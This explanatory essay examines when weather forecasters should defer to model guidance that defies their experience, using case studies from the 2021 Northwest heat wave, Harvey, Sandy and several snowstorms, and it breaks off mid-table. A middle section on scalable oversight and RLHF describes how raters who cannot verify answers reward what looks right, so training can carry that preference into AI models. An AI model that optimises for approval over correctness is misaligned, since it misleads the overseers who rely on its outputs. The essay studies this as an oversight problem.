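# When overseers should defer to machine predictions that contradict expert intuition

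## What the overseer has to decide

Many professionals now start from a computer's prediction, and experienced ones sometimes find it hard to believe. Suppose that on a Wednesday in June, a weather model predicts that a town will reach 46 °C (115 °F) on Saturday afternoon. The highest temperature ever measured there is 41 °C (106 °F). The forecaster on duty, who has worked in the area for twenty years, thinks 46 is absurd but has to publish a number before the shift ends. If the forecast is 41 and Saturday reaches 46, hospitals and families will have prepared for too little heat. If the forecast is 46 and Saturday reaches only 38, the town will have opened cooling centres unnecessarily, and some people may ignore the next warning.

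The forecaster could make a reasonable case either way. A weather station's record usually covers some decades, so a day can be hotter than any in it. Forecasters in western North America had to judge such guidance in June 2021. But a software fault can also produce such a number. *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026) describes one in the system that the US National Weather Service uses to combine its models. The system corrects each new forecast for the models' errors over the past few months. When the models predict the first heat wave of the season, those errors come from late winter and spring, and the correction can make an already hot forecast even hotter. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-70* (2026) announced a repair for anomalous temperatures that, among other things, gives older days less weight in the correction. The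 forecaster therefore can't tell from the number alone whether the 46 is a warning or a fault.

The forecaster here is an *overseer*, meaning the person or body that decides whether to accept, change or reject a model's output.

### How guidance becomes an official forecast

Bloomer's *The Challenges and Complexities of Weather Forecasting* describes how a forecaster starts a shift by reviewing satellite imagery, surface data and precipitation reports, and getting a briefing from colleagues. Programs help turn the observations into an *analysis*, which the National Weather Service describes as a graphical representation of current conditions. A forecast model needs those conditions in numerical form as its starting point. For the next few hours, a forecaster can mostly project the observed movement of existing weather systems forward. Beyond about a day, forecasts rely more on the models,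 which simulate how the atmosphere will develop.

One such simulation is a *run*. No analysis is exact, and small errors at the start tend to grow, so forecasting centres also produce an *ensemble*, which is many runs of a model from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of the results shows the model's uncertainty. A forecaster faces a different problem when nearly every run puts Saturday between 44 and 47 °C than when two runs out of fifty reach 46 and the others stay below 40. The spread can still mislead, because a fault that all the runs share will not make them disagree.

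The Weather Service draws on many models and ensembles that often disagree, and its National Blend of Models combines them. For temperature, as Manikin and Rudack explain, the blend's software tracks each model's errors, generally over 60 to 120 days, adjusts the new forecast for them, and gives more weight to the models that have recently done best at forecasting that far ahead. The blend produces a single value for each place and time, a range of outcomes, and the probability of passing various thresholds. This kind of output is *model guidance*, which is what a forecasting model gives a human forecaster before any human changes it. The *official forecast* is what the forecaster or agency publishes after seeing the guidance.

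How much people edit the blend depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Four to seven days ahead, over the contiguous United States, the blend serves as the official gridded forecast, and the Weather Prediction Center, a national office, makes only minor edits in consultation with the local offices. From the current day to three days ahead, each local office starts from the blend and makes its own edits, although the Weather Service intends to move this range to a national process as well. The local forecaster therefore decides Saturday's number, while a prediction of 46 for Sunday would be published nearly unchanged unless the national office edited it.

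The edit is simple. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecast Process*, forecasters rarely start from scratch. They open a map grid in an editing program, select all or part of it, and raise or lower the values or set a specific one. They also compare their grid with those of neighbouring offices and resolve discrepancies before publishing, so a forecaster who wants 41 may have to resolve the difference with a colleague in the next district who has kept 46. Software then writes the public forecast from the finished grids.

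### Physics-based and AI models

The guidance comes from two kinds of models. A physics-based model starts from the analysis and applies the physical and dynamical equations that govern the atmosphere (American Meteorological Society, 2021). Its forecasts go wrong partly because observations are limited and the methods that turn them into an analysis are imperfect.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) built an AI weather model, the AIFS, that uses learned statistical patterns instead of physical equations. It learned them from reconstructions of past weather going back to 1979, and was then tuned on ECMWF's more recent analyses. The AIFS still takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system, so an error in those conditions can affect both systems' forecasts. In July 2025, ECMWF put an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts into operation alongside its physics-based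 ensemble. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AI ensemble beat leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and ran more than ten times faster using about a thousandth of the energy. It also used a coarser grid, 31 km compared with 9 km for the physics-based ensemble.

American guidance now mixes the two kinds of model. NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026) lists two AI systems among the blend's new inputs. A forecaster looking at the 46 may not know which kind of model pushed it up, and for a record the difference could matter. A physics-based model calculates a temperature above the record with the same equations it uses for any other temperature. An AI model was trained on several decades of actual weather, and people have to score its forecasts to find out how well it does outside that range.

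### Judging by looks

Bloomer writes that forecasters decide which models to rely on by how well the models are handling the current weather, how realistic their output is, and how consistent they are from one run to the next. Forecasters may also decide to rely on none of them that day. Comparing a model with the current weather brings in evidence from outside the model, but judging whether its output is realistic does not necessarily do so. A forecaster who drops the 46 because it looks wrong has made a *plausibility check*, which means accepting or rejecting an output by whether it looks right to an expert, without independent evidence. What looks right depends heavily on *climatology*, the record of what has usually happened at a place and time of year, and that record cannot contain an event that has not happened yet.

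*Deference* means adopting the model's output despite disagreeing with it, as when the forecaster publishes 46 while still thinking it too high. A forecaster who had expected 46 anyway is merely agreeing. An *override* means replacing or adjusting the model's output by human judgement, which includes publishing 41 or compromising at 43.

Overriding has serious defenders. According to a training lesson from UCAR, a consortium of universities that supports atmospheric research, experienced forecasters can recognise unfolding weather patterns in a way that computer models cannot. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm can give the probability of a storm's track, but does not use live aircraft and satellite data to determine the storm's present structure. A *broken-leg cue* is a decisive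 fact about the case that the expert knows and the model does not use. The name comes from the example of someone who regularly goes to the cinema on Fridays but will stay home with a broken leg. A forecaster has such a cue if they know that thick wildfire smoke will cover the town on Saturday and that the models leave smoke out, but not if they just feel that 46 is too much.

An output can be right or wrong, and it can look believable or not. A forecaster who goes by the plausibility check alone will end up in one of four situations:

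| | Output looks believable | Output looks unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | The forecaster accepts a correct output | The forecaster rejects a correct output (costly) |
| Output is wrong | The forecaster accepts a wrong output (costly) | The forecaster rejects a wrong output |

The harmful mistakes are rejecting a correct output and accepting a wrong one. If 46 was right and the forecaster published 41, the office discarded a correct warning. If the guidance had instead given 33 °C, an ordinary June temperature, and Saturday had then reached 46, the town would have been just as unprepared, and nobody in the office would have had a reason to check. This second mistake is harder to catch, because colleagues can see an override and ask about it, while a believable wrong number can be published without anyone noticing that there was a decision to make.

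On Wednesday the forecaster can see whether the output looks plausible, but not whether it is correct. The plausibility check is therefore useful only to the extent that plausible forecasts are more likely to be correct. It fails for unprecedented events, because a correct forecast of one will look wrong to anyone who judges by the past.

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to abandon a model after seeing it err, even when it errs less than people do, and it leads overseers to reject good outputs. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept machine output and neglect evidence against it. To avoid both, a forecaster would want to know the model's *false alarm rate*, which is how often it predicts an event (here, a record-breaking temperature) in cases where the event does not occur.

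### The same choice with AI answers

People who judge the answers of chatbots and other AI systems face the same choice, but many of those answers are never scored. The forecaster will know the temperature by Saturday evening. The Weather Service's Meteorological Development Laboratory routinely compares the human forecast with the guidance, as *Verification of the National Blend of Models* describes. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) added public web pages that plot how the agency's AI models perform against observations. Over the years, such scoring builds a record of who was right when forecaster and model disagreed. Some AI answers are also scored quickly, for instance when a program passes or fails its tests. For advice on a legal strategy or a research plan, a comparable measurement may arrive years too late or not exist.

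*Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not produce or fully check themselves. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues want supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. They use an example from Ajeya Cotra in which non-clinicians must get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. The non-clinicians can question the model and check its answers for consistency, but they have "no straightforward way to be certain" that their decisions are correct. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue that the volume of AI output could also overwhelm human reviewers, long before the output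 becomes too hard for experts to understand. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises almost the same question the forecaster faces: what should the person in charge do when a system trained with such methods behaves in a way that looks wrong? The system may have made a mistake, or the overseer may have failed to follow something correct.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, brings human judgement in earlier, by training a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model of those raters, score highly. In the basic recipe in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing a person two answers and asking which is better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that comparing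 pairs helps with the inconsistency of direct scores. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and can then score any answer. Finally, the language model generates many answers, and developers adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert calls this reward signal at best a proxy. A rater who cannot verify either answer may well pick the one that looks right, which is a plausibility check, and training on approval then carries that preference into the model. By contrast, an AI weather model learns from a reconstruction of the weather that occurred, regardless of what forecasters thought of it.

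The National Blend of Models has the same divide on a smaller scale. For temperature, the Weather Service has a good enough analysis of what actually happened to weight each model by its past errors, and the weights change from one forecast cycle to the next. It has no such analysis for visibility, snow accumulation or the probability of precipitation, so forecasters and researchers decided which models deserved the most weight, and those weights stay the same from cycle to cycle. Manikin and Rudack call these decisions "very subjective" and report that the team is trying to improve them with some performance metrics.

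## Correct forecasts that experts found hard to believe

A forecaster can call guidance absurd in conversation and still publish it. The disbelief harms the public only if it changes the official forecast, and accounts written afterwards often confuse doubting the guidance with changing the forecast. In each of the four cases below, guidance predicted weather far outside local experience and was right at least in outline. People remember such cases partly because the guidance was right, so they are useful for studying what forecasters did with it and what they could have known at the time, but not for estimating how often such guidance is wrong.

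### The Pacific Northwest heat wave of June 2021

Before June 2021, the highest temperature on record at Portland's airport was 107 °F (42 °C). About ten days before the heat wave arrived, forecast models began to show 110 to 120 °F (43 to 49 °C) in the Pacific Northwest. Larry O'Neill, Oregon's state climatologist, said in an interview that the conversation among meteorologists quickly turned to "what is wrong with these models" and why they were showing something that was obviously not going to happen (Hasenstab, 2021, *Oregon meteorologist talks heat wave, causes and what's next*). Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at UCLA, told E&E News that he and many others had been sceptical too.

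Forecasters had some reason to doubt predictions of the June 2021 heat in the Pacific Northwest. The University of Washington's *A New Paper Synthesizing Studies on the June 2021 Pacific Northwest Heat* (2025) summarises a review of more than 70 articles on the event. Studies based on historical data put the chance of such temperatures at 0.1 to 0.5% a year, while estimates from climate models ranged from once in 56 years to once in 100,000 years. Researchers calculated these figures afterwards, but anyone who knew the local records would have guessed that such heat was unlikely. Forecasters had also seen extreme long-range model runs before. Karl (2021), who writes a local weather blog, recalled that most "weather geeks" laughed at first.

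The official national forecasts show little sign of this disbelief. On 19 June, a week before the worst of the heat, forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center (2021) blended the American, European and Canadian models, giving the European model slightly more weight because it agreed better with its own ensemble average. Even the ensemble averages put the high-pressure system over the region at more than three standard deviations above normal, and the forecasters wrote that record highs were likely to spread. Three days later, the centre's *Extended Forecast Discussion* (2021) opened with a headline about a dangerous heat wave and record temperatures.

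It was harder to predict how hot any one city would get. On Monday 21 June, a week before the peak, the Seattle meteorologist Cliff Mass discussed the model forecasts in a blog post, *The Greatest Heat Wave In Northwest History?* (Mass, 2021). The European model predicted 109 °F for Portland the following Monday. The University of Washington's high-resolution system predicted 120 °F for Portland and 110 °F for Seattle, where the record was 103 °F. "This is so nuts I can't believe it," Mass wrote.

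Mass also gave a meteorological reason for doubt. The heat depended on a tropical disturbance meeting the jet stream over the western Pacific, and a slight change in the disturbance's strength or path could alter the whole pattern downstream. The American ensemble reflected this uncertainty. Its high-resolution run predicted 111 for Seattle, while the ensemble average was only 90. Mass expected the mid-90s in Seattle and historic heat in Portland. His Seattle forecast proved far too low, but it was higher than the ensemble average.

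In *Record Heat Increasingly Likely Next Weekend!*, also written on 21 June, another local forecaster, Charlie Phillips, noted that the American model forecast 120 for Portland the following Monday. He put the city's theoretical maximum at about 110 or 111, citing its elevation, vegetation and latitude and its lack of strong warming from air descending off the mountains. He was right that 120 was too high. That run was the hottest in its ensemble, and the university's 120 was not independent support, because the university's system takes its large-scale conditions from the American model. But the airport passed his limit on Sunday and reached 116 on Monday. Phillips had listed sensible physical factors without calculating the limit from them, so it was still largely a plausibility check.

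The clearest link between doubt and an official forecast comes from the same day, when John Bumgardner of the National Weather Service's Portland office spoke to Mesh (2021) for *A "Heat Dome" Could Send Portland Temperatures to 110 Degrees Next Week*. The European model had predicted 110 °F for Tuesday 29 June. Bumgardner said the office was fairly confident of 100 in many places but "hesitant to forecast anything quite that hot." He noted that forecasts a week ahead are very uncertain, and that wildfire smoke had kept temperatures below an expected 100 the summer before. Smoke would have been a broken-leg cue if he had known it was coming again, but he was only citing a precedent. His caution about timing was better founded. Portland passed 100 on 26, 27 and 28 June and then dropped back below it, so an official forecast of 110 for that Tuesday would have been right about the scale of the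 heat but at least ten degrees too high for the day.

#### What the ensemble showed by 23 June

Two days later, forecasters had much better evidence. In *Predicting the unprecedented*, Emerton, Brimicombe and colleagues (2022) evaluated ECMWF's forecasts for an area around Lytton, a town in British Columbia. They compared each forecast with the model's climatology, a set of 1,200 forecasts for the same place made by running the model on dates from the previous 20 years. This comparison shows how unusual a forecast is for the model, regardless of whether an expert finds it realistic.

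From 14 June, the ensemble consistently showed some chance of temperatures above the highest of the 1,200. By 18 June, every member was well above average. By 23 June, two days before the heat wave began and five days before its peak, all 50 members and ECMWF's separate high-resolution forecast were above the highest of the 1,200.

A forecaster seeing this could no longer attribute the result to one faulty run. But all the runs could still share a fault, and Emerton and colleagues caution that a single heat wave can't show how skilful the forecasts are in general. They also chose Lytton afterwards, because the heat and a subsequent fire had hit it so hard. To judge how much weight "50 out of 50" deserves, a forecaster would need to see the other times it happened.

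Both the ensemble and the high-resolution forecast were too cool, whereas sceptics had expected them to be too hot. Lytton reached 49.6 °C (121 °F), about 5 °C above the previous Canadian record. A week ahead, the high-resolution forecast had placed the high-pressure system too far south and east, which made places further north look safer than they were. Even one to three days ahead, its temperatures were 2 to 5 °C too low across large areas.

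On 24 June, Mass (2021) still found the forecast hard to believe, writing in *Incredible Temperatures Are Being Predicted and Confidence Is Now High* that his "natural inclination is to dismiss it". He reasoned that either the region was about to have some of its most extraordinary weather in decades or nearly every weather prediction system had a major flaw. He deferred to the forecast because several modelling systems agreed, as did most runs in the large ensembles. The systems in agreement included the European one, which had different developers and processed observations differently.

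In *'Jaw-dropping' forecast is warning sign of climate change's future impact in Washington* (Bush and Bernton, 2021), Joe Boomgard-Zagrodnik, an agricultural meteorology researcher at Washington State University, said he had first wondered whether the models were "being wonky". He then assessed the data himself.

#### What the Portland office published

Portland's official forecasts were lower than the model guidance for the same days. On 23 June, *An Historical Heat Wave with Record-Breaking Temperatures over the Northwest* (Mass, 2021) reported European model highs of 110 °F on Sunday and about 114 °F on Monday. The Portland office issued a heat watch the same day, calling temperatures of 98 to 103 °F likely across the region and 103 to 108 °F possible in places (republished by Whole Community News in *Heat wave Friday through Monday could break June records*, 2021). *Weather service warns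 of dangerous and historic heat wave in Pacific Northwest* (Anchorage Daily News, 2021) gave 107 °F as Portland's possible high for Sunday, which would have tied the record.

By the evening of 24 June, the office was forecasting a temperature above the record. Its *Area Forecast Discussion* (2021) forecast 109°F for Sunday and explained that the models had kept trending upward. That day, the National Blend of Models predicted 112°F for Sunday, and the European model predicted 111°F.

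| Forecast for Portland (°F) | Sunday 27 June | Monday 28 June |
|---|---|---|
| European model, 23 June | 110 | About 114 |
| Official heat watch for the region, 23 June | 98–103 likely, 103–108 in places | Still hot, but Sunday warmest |
| National Blend of Models, 24 June | 112 | 108 |
| Official forecast, evening of 24 June | 109 | A few degrees below Sunday |
| Official forecast for inland areas, early 25 June | 105–110 | A few degrees below Sunday |
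| **Observed** | **112** | **116** |

The official forecast for Sunday followed the guidance upward but stayed below it, and the guidance was closer to what happened. The forecast was two or three degrees below the guidance on 24 June and at least that far below it on 23 June, although the office may have written that day's watch before the latest model run arrived.

The Portland office of the National Weather Service expected a low-pressure system offshore to push the hot air slightly east on Monday and lower the highs by a few degrees, and it repeated this in the discussion it issued early on 25 June. The blend also had Monday four degrees cooler than Sunday. Instead, Monday was the hottest day, at 116 according to the Oregon Encyclopedia's *Heat Dome 2021*, eight degrees above the blend's forecast. The forecasters' largest error in these days therefore came from a forecast on which they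 and the blend agreed. The European model had been much closer on 23 June, with a forecast of 114, but Mass had warned that Monday was far more uncertain than the weekend, so a forecaster who had decided to defer to the guidance would still have had to choose which guidance to follow.

In Seattle, the gap between the model guidance and the official forecast was wider. On 23 June the European model predicted 101 degrees on Sunday and about 105 on Monday at the airport, while the official forecast for downtown was 97 and 94. The difference in location probably explains only part of the 11-degree gap on Monday. The Weather Service later raised its Seattle forecast to 98 for Saturday, 103 for Sunday and 106 for Monday, according to The Washington Post's *'Historic, dangerous, prolonged and unprecedented' heat wave swells over Pacific Northwest* (2021). The new figures for Sunday and Monday were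 slightly higher than the National Blend of Models had predicted on 24 June.

#### Did disbelief lower the official forecast?

The Portland discussions do not record anyone lowering a number because it looked absurd. Skeptical Science offers another explanation, that Weather Service forecasters generally avoid extreme model solutions until an event is close because they do not want the public forecast to swing back and forth. A forecaster who follows this practice will publish a less extreme forecast than the guidance shows, whether or not they believe the guidance. The practice makes sense when extreme runs often disappear the next day. It does more harm when run after run shows the same thing, because the public then learns gradually what the forecaster could have told them at once.

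ForecastWatch, a company that evaluates forecasts, compared the American model with the Weather Service and sixteen other forecast providers for 25 to 30 June. It reported that the model came within 1 °F of the actual highs every day from a week ahead to two days ahead. The Weather Service and the other providers were still forecasting temperatures that were too low one day before the hottest days, and those with more human input were especially slow to adjust. ForecastWatch attributed this to the risk of forecasting heat on a scale that had never occurred.

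This is evidence that human editing made the forecasts worse, but it has limits. The American model can't have been as accurate as claimed in every run and every city, because the run Phillips described on 21 June forecast a temperature for Portland on Monday that was four degrees too high. An average over several places can hide errors of that size. Providers with more human input may also differ from the others in ways besides editing, such as the models they start from.

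Other assessments are more favorable. *Pacific Northwest Heat Wave*, a later paper that Mass co-wrote, calls the weather forecasts for the event excellent. The CMOS Bulletin's *The Unprecedented Pacific Northwest Heatwave of June 2021* reports that record-breaking temperatures were successfully forecast at least three days before the heat wave began. These assessments are consistent with ForecastWatch's, because a forecast can correctly predict a record and still be several degrees too low. Both 109 and 112 would have broken Portland's record as it stood on 24 June, and the office had already issued an excessive heat warning for Saturday to Monday. The three-degree error may not have changed what many people did. The previous day's watch, by contrast, had forecast 98 to 103, a much more familiar level of heat.

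The early doubts were more reasonable than they look in hindsight. Eleven days ahead, according to ForecastWatch, forecasts were still 20 to 45 °F too low across much of the region. On 21 June, the ensembles disagreed and one prominent run was too hot. By 23 June, the forecasts for the weekend had converged, though Monday remained uncertain for longer. At that point, forecasters had little reason to predict much lower weekend temperatures, other than how extreme the numbers looked.

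### Hurricane Harvey, 2017

Hurricane Harvey came ashore in Texas on 25 August 2017, stalled, and dropped 35 to 60 inches of rain over five days. Nederland, a town near the Louisiana border, recorded 60.58 inches (1,539 mm), the most for any storm in the contiguous United States. The National Weather Service's official assessment of its own performance, *August/September 2017 Hurricane Harvey* (2018), describes how the forecasts developed.

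A week before landfall, the ensemble forecasts differed on whether the storm would re-form after crossing the Yucatán Peninsula and whether it would then hit Mexico or the United States. Once it was clear that the storm would make landfall in Texas, global and regional models predicted very heavy rain in the southeast of the state. When the model totals reached 50 inches, even a former director of the National Hurricane Center found them hard to believe. But a former director doesn't decide what the centre publishes, so the official forecasts have to be judged separately.

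Those forecasts predicted extreme rainfall. The Weather Prediction Center began highlighting the rain threat on 19 August. Its first forecast of the storm's total rainfall, on 24 August, had a maximum above 20 inches. Working with the hurricane centre and the local offices, its forecasters then raised the maximum in steps to 50 inches. The gradual increase could reflect reluctance, as in Portland, or it could mean that forecasters were promptly following guidance that kept increasing. According to the assessment, the models had indicated a catastrophic event a few days ahead, "so it was not a surprise" to the national centres and local offices.

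On Friday 25 August, the centre also placed much of greater Houston under its highest category of flash flood risk for the period starting on Sunday morning. It had never before used that category three days ahead. Catastrophic flooding struck Houston that Sunday.

The assessment gives several reasons why forecasters were willing to predict so much rain. Harvey was a large, slow-moving system, and the models' forecasts of it were consistent from one run to the next, which justified more confidence than usual in the rainfall forecast. After several years with many large floods, the national centre had also been holding frequent conference calls about rainfall forecasts with local offices in Texas and neighbouring states. From 2017, those offices had to start from the national rainfall forecast. However, no single office had final authority over the official numbers, and the national forecasters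 could only try to persuade their colleagues.

The published forecasts still had large errors. They put too much rain on the central Texas coast and inland, including parts of the San Antonio and Austin area, and too little on the upper coast and southwest Louisiana. On average, the centre of the predicted rain was about 110 miles southwest of where the heaviest rain fell. As late as 26 August, the five-day forecast was still too dry between Houston and Lake Charles. The models had the same bias early in the storm, so forecasters who deferred to them adopted the error as well as the warning. The published forecast of fifty inches was remarkable, but it was still about ten inches below the highest measurement.

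The Weather Service was assessing itself, with a team mostly of its own staff, so its praise for the "outstanding" rainfall forecasts deserves some caution. According to the assessment, many local officials wanted but did not get probabilities, especially for rainfall, early enough to use in evacuation decisions, which large cities often have to make more than 48 hours ahead. A forecaster who privately doubts an extreme total can help those officials by publishing the chance of reaching it, instead of choosing between the extreme number and a milder one.

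### Hurricane Sandy, 2012

For a time, forecasters set aside a correct prediction of Hurricane Sandy's path. In late October 2012, Sandy moved north from the Caribbean. Hurricanes that reach the latitudes of the eastern United States usually curve northeast into the open Atlantic. About a week before landfall, the European model predicted that Sandy would instead turn left into the East Coast. Five of the six top models predicted otherwise, and forecasters treated the European track as an outlier.

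Discounting the European model was defensible on the evidence forecasters had. When one model disagrees with five others and with what storms normally do in the area, it is usually wrong. A forecaster who always followed the most alarming model would issue many warnings for hurricanes that stay at sea. The argument for taking the European model more seriously was that it had a strong record, and that counting models as votes treats them as equally skilful and independent of one another. But a strong overall record does not show that a model is right on a particular day when it disagrees with all the others.

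The disagreement over Sandy also differed from the one in Portland, where people had trouble believing something that most models eventually predicted. Forecasters who rejected the European model's track for Sandy had more than intuition to go on, because five models supported the more familiar outcome.

The National Hurricane Center's official tracks ran between the European model's track and those of the other models. Forecasters measure track error as the distance in nautical miles between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre, so a compromise guards against a large error. Suppose two models predict positions 600 nautical miles apart for a storm in five days' time, and one of them is exactly right. A forecaster who picks one model will be off by either 0 or 600 nautical miles, while one who forecasts the midpoint will be off by 300 whichever model is right.

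Drawing a storm's track halfway between two models' forecasts is a sensible way to avoid the largest errors, but it can describe a future that neither model predicts. If one model has the storm hitting New Jersey and the other has it far out at sea, the halfway track may pass some distance offshore. People on the coast need to know whether the storm is coming, and the halfway track alone doesn't show them that the models disagree. A forecaster can keep that track and still say plainly that one credible model predicts landfall.

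As the storm came closer, the other models shifted towards the coast and the official forecast track followed. Sandy came ashore near Brigantine, New Jersey, on the evening of 29 October. Later analyses examined why the European model had predicted the turn first, but forecasters did not have those results when they had to choose between the models.

### The March 1993 storm

About five days before the storm of 12–14 March 1993, often called the Storm of the Century, models predicted that an exceptionally intense low-pressure system would move up the East Coast of the United States and bring heavy snow to a huge area. Five-day forecasts were considerably less accurate then than they are today, so forecasters had less reason to trust the prediction. They still acted early on the record-breaking prediction, rather than waiting for a milder model run or forecasting a more ordinary winter storm.

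Forecasters publicly warned of a major storm five days ahead, and some state governors declared emergencies before the snow began. The storm then brought blizzard conditions and heavy snow from the Deep South to New England. This case shows that experts can publish a forecast with no precedent in their own experience when successive model runs keep supporting it. It does not prove that acting five days ahead is always right, because the same decision would have looked reckless if the storm had moved out to sea.

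The early warnings were mainly about snow, wind and cold further north. The models underestimated how quickly the storm would strengthen over the Gulf of Mexico. In the early hours of 13 March, its winds pushed a storm surge of up to about 12 feet (3.7 m) onto Florida's Gulf coast. The surge drowned people in communities that had received little warning of it.

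## Believable forecasts that were wrong

Forecasters have little reason to question guidance that is too mild, like the 1993 guidance for Florida's Gulf coast. But they have also believed extreme predictions that were wrong. In 2001, 2013 and 2015, forecasters told large American cities to expect heavy snow, and some of those cities got very little. They believed the predictions because several models agreed, or because the model that made them had been right about a famous storm.

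### Two snowstorms on which the models agreed

HPC's *The March 2001 East Coast Storm* goes through the forecasts day by day. HPC was a national forecasting office and is now the Weather Prediction Center. A week ahead, the models disagreed and HPC expected the storm to move out to sea. By Thursday 1 March the models were converging on a major storm off the mid-Atlantic coast, and on Friday HPC warned of a possible blizzard with two feet of snow. Shoppers emptied the shelves over the weekend, and on Monday schools closed and airlines cancelled flights.

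The Baltimore–Washington area got mostly rain, with an inch of snow or less, according to ScienceBlog's *Winter Storm Leaves Lots of Snow in Its Wake* (2001). Boston got up to a foot, and parts of inland New England got about two feet. The forecasters had partly corrected themselves in time. On Saturday they lowered the chance of a major snowfall between Washington and New York, but still expressed high confidence in possible blizzard conditions across the wider region. HPC concluded that the public had not grasped the uncertainty. NOAA's press release on Friday and press conference on Saturday may have made the original warning hard to take back.

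The ensemble output had shown that this forecast was unusually uncertain. *The Snow Storm of 4-6 March 2001*, a review by NCEP, which runs the main US models, describes charts that estimate how reliable a forecast is. On Friday's charts, the estimate for this weather system was 94% one day ahead, 38% three days ahead and 73% five days ahead. Reliability normally falls with each extra day, but here it was lowest three days ahead, when the storm would affect the coast. Forecasters could see this on the day HPC mentioned two feet.

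NCEP also found that the ensemble members had probably shared an error. In forecasts made three, five and seven days ahead, all 120 members underestimated the strength of the low-pressure area a few miles above the ground in a region south of the Great Lakes. If small errors in the starting conditions had been the only problem, some members should have overestimated it. NCEP called this an indication, but not proof, of a fault in the model, and thought the fault might not be very serious.

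Twelve years later, the models agreed even more closely on a forecast for Washington. On the evening of 5 March 2013, nearly all of them predicted that the next day's precipitation would be heavy enough to fall as snow. Forecasters predicted 5 to 10 inches for Washington and Baltimore, and the federal government closed its offices. Freedman (2013), in *D.C. Snow No-Show A Lesson in Forecasting Uncertainty*, reports that 0.2 inches fell.

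Temperatures near the ground would start above freezing, so the forecast of snow depended on the precipitation being heavy. Snow melts as it falls into warmer air, and the melting cools that air. If enough snow falls, it can cool the air enough for later snow to reach the ground without melting. If less falls, the city gets rain. A model that overestimates the precipitation can therefore also predict snow where there will be rain.

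The American models overestimated the precipitation. According to *The D.C. Snowstorm Forecast Failure* (Mass, 2013), the main US global model, the GFS, predicted 1.7 inches of water for Washington, and the NAM, a more detailed regional model, predicted even more. The European model's forecast of about 1 inch was better, but it didn't clearly rule out a snowstorm, because an inch of water makes roughly ten inches of snow if it all falls as snow.

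Mass pointed to several warning signs that forecasters could have seen beforehand:

- Both the European and the American models showed above-freezing air, about 5,000 feet up, moving in from the ocean towards the city.
- The spread of the US ensemble forecasts for 24-hour snowfall was 5 to 10 inches, about as large as the amount that forecasters were predicting.
- A statistical program that turns GFS output into local forecasts predicted rain for most of the day at Washington National Airport, with a low of 35 °F (2 °C) and a high of 41 °F (5 °C).

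The airport forecast is the most striking of these signs, because it came from one of the models that forecasters thought was predicting heavy snow. None of the signs was a broken-leg cue, because the models already accounted for the warm air, and anyone who looked beyond the snowfall maps could see the uncertainty in the guidance. Forecasters couldn't have known from the spread alone that the snow would fail to arrive, but it was a good reason not to sound sure.

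Wes Junker, a winter weather expert at the Capital Weather Gang, The Washington Post's forecasting team, told Freedman that forecasters have little choice but to follow the models when every one of them predicts a big storm. He added that the team may have given too little weight to the March sun, which hinders daytime snow accumulation. On the Sunday before the storm, the team had published a 30% chance that the city would get no more than an inch or so, but it played down this possibility the day before the storm. Jason Samenow, its chief meteorologist, called that a major communication error and explained that some readers regard percentages as a cop-out. The team had weakened a useful estimate of its own uncertainty just before people had to decide what to do.

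### Why models can be wrong together

Junker's rule works well if the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of five models misses badly in 20% of storms. If the misses are independent, all five will miss together in only about one storm in 3,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). Now suppose a quarter of each model's misses come from a fault that all five share. They will then miss together in at least 5% of storms, or one in 20. Each model is as accurate as before, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

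Models that share data can share errors. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Franklin, 2016) lists the models that the National Hurricane Center averages into its consensus forecasts. For 2016 the centre added a version of a regional model, COAMPS-TC, that takes its starting conditions and the weather at the edges of its map from the GFS. Adding it made sense because it had performed well. But if the GFS starts with a mistaken picture of the atmosphere, this model starts with the same mistake, and a forecaster who treats the two as independent will be too confident.

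Models can also share a way of simplifying the atmosphere. Cumulus clouds are too small for a global model to simulate one by one, so modellers use a formula for their combined effect. *Why Did the ECMWF Forecast Joaquin So Well?* (Henson, 2015) describes an experiment in which Nicholas Bassill of the University at Albany ran one model nine times for Hurricane Sandy, changing only this formula. The simulated storm hit the northeastern United States with the European model's formula but stayed at sea with the formulas from the GFS and the NAM. Two teams with separate models could therefore forecast the same wrong track because they had chosen similar formulas for clouds.

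AI weather models can make errors similar to those of physics-based models. The Eyewall's *Recapping the mammoth Blizzard of 2026* compared forecasts for the northeastern United States with what fell. The GFS correctly predicted the higher totals in Delaware, on Long Island and in southeastern New England, though it was somewhat too wet overall. The European model was much too dry. The AI versions of both models did similarly, although the European AI model was somewhat better than the physics-based one. A single storm can't show why, but the two European models share their starting conditions, so a forecaster shouldn't treat agreement between them as full confirmation.

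The same caution applies to successive runs of one model. Forecasters had good reason to trust the guidance for Harvey because it was consistent from run to run. Such consistency makes a forecast less likely to be a fluke of one set of starting conditions, but every run repeats the model's simplifications, so they may all be wrong for the same reason.

### The New York blizzard forecast of January 2015

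After Sandy, the European model was very highly regarded. By the weekend of 24 and 25 January 2015, most models showed an intense storm moving up the East Coast, but they differed on how close to land it would pass. The European model and the NAM showed it passing close enough to bury New York City in snow. The GFS, the UK Met Office model and the Canadian model showed it staying further out.

The US National Weather Service sided with the European model and the NAM. *Forecast Lessons from the Northeast Snowstorm* (Mass, 2015) gives the official forecast, the ensemble's range and a rough citywide total for the snow that fell. MeteoPT's *Why the forecasts were wrong, and what they got right* quotes CNN meteorologist Brandon Miller's figures for the three main models.

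| Snow for New York City | Inches |
|---|---|
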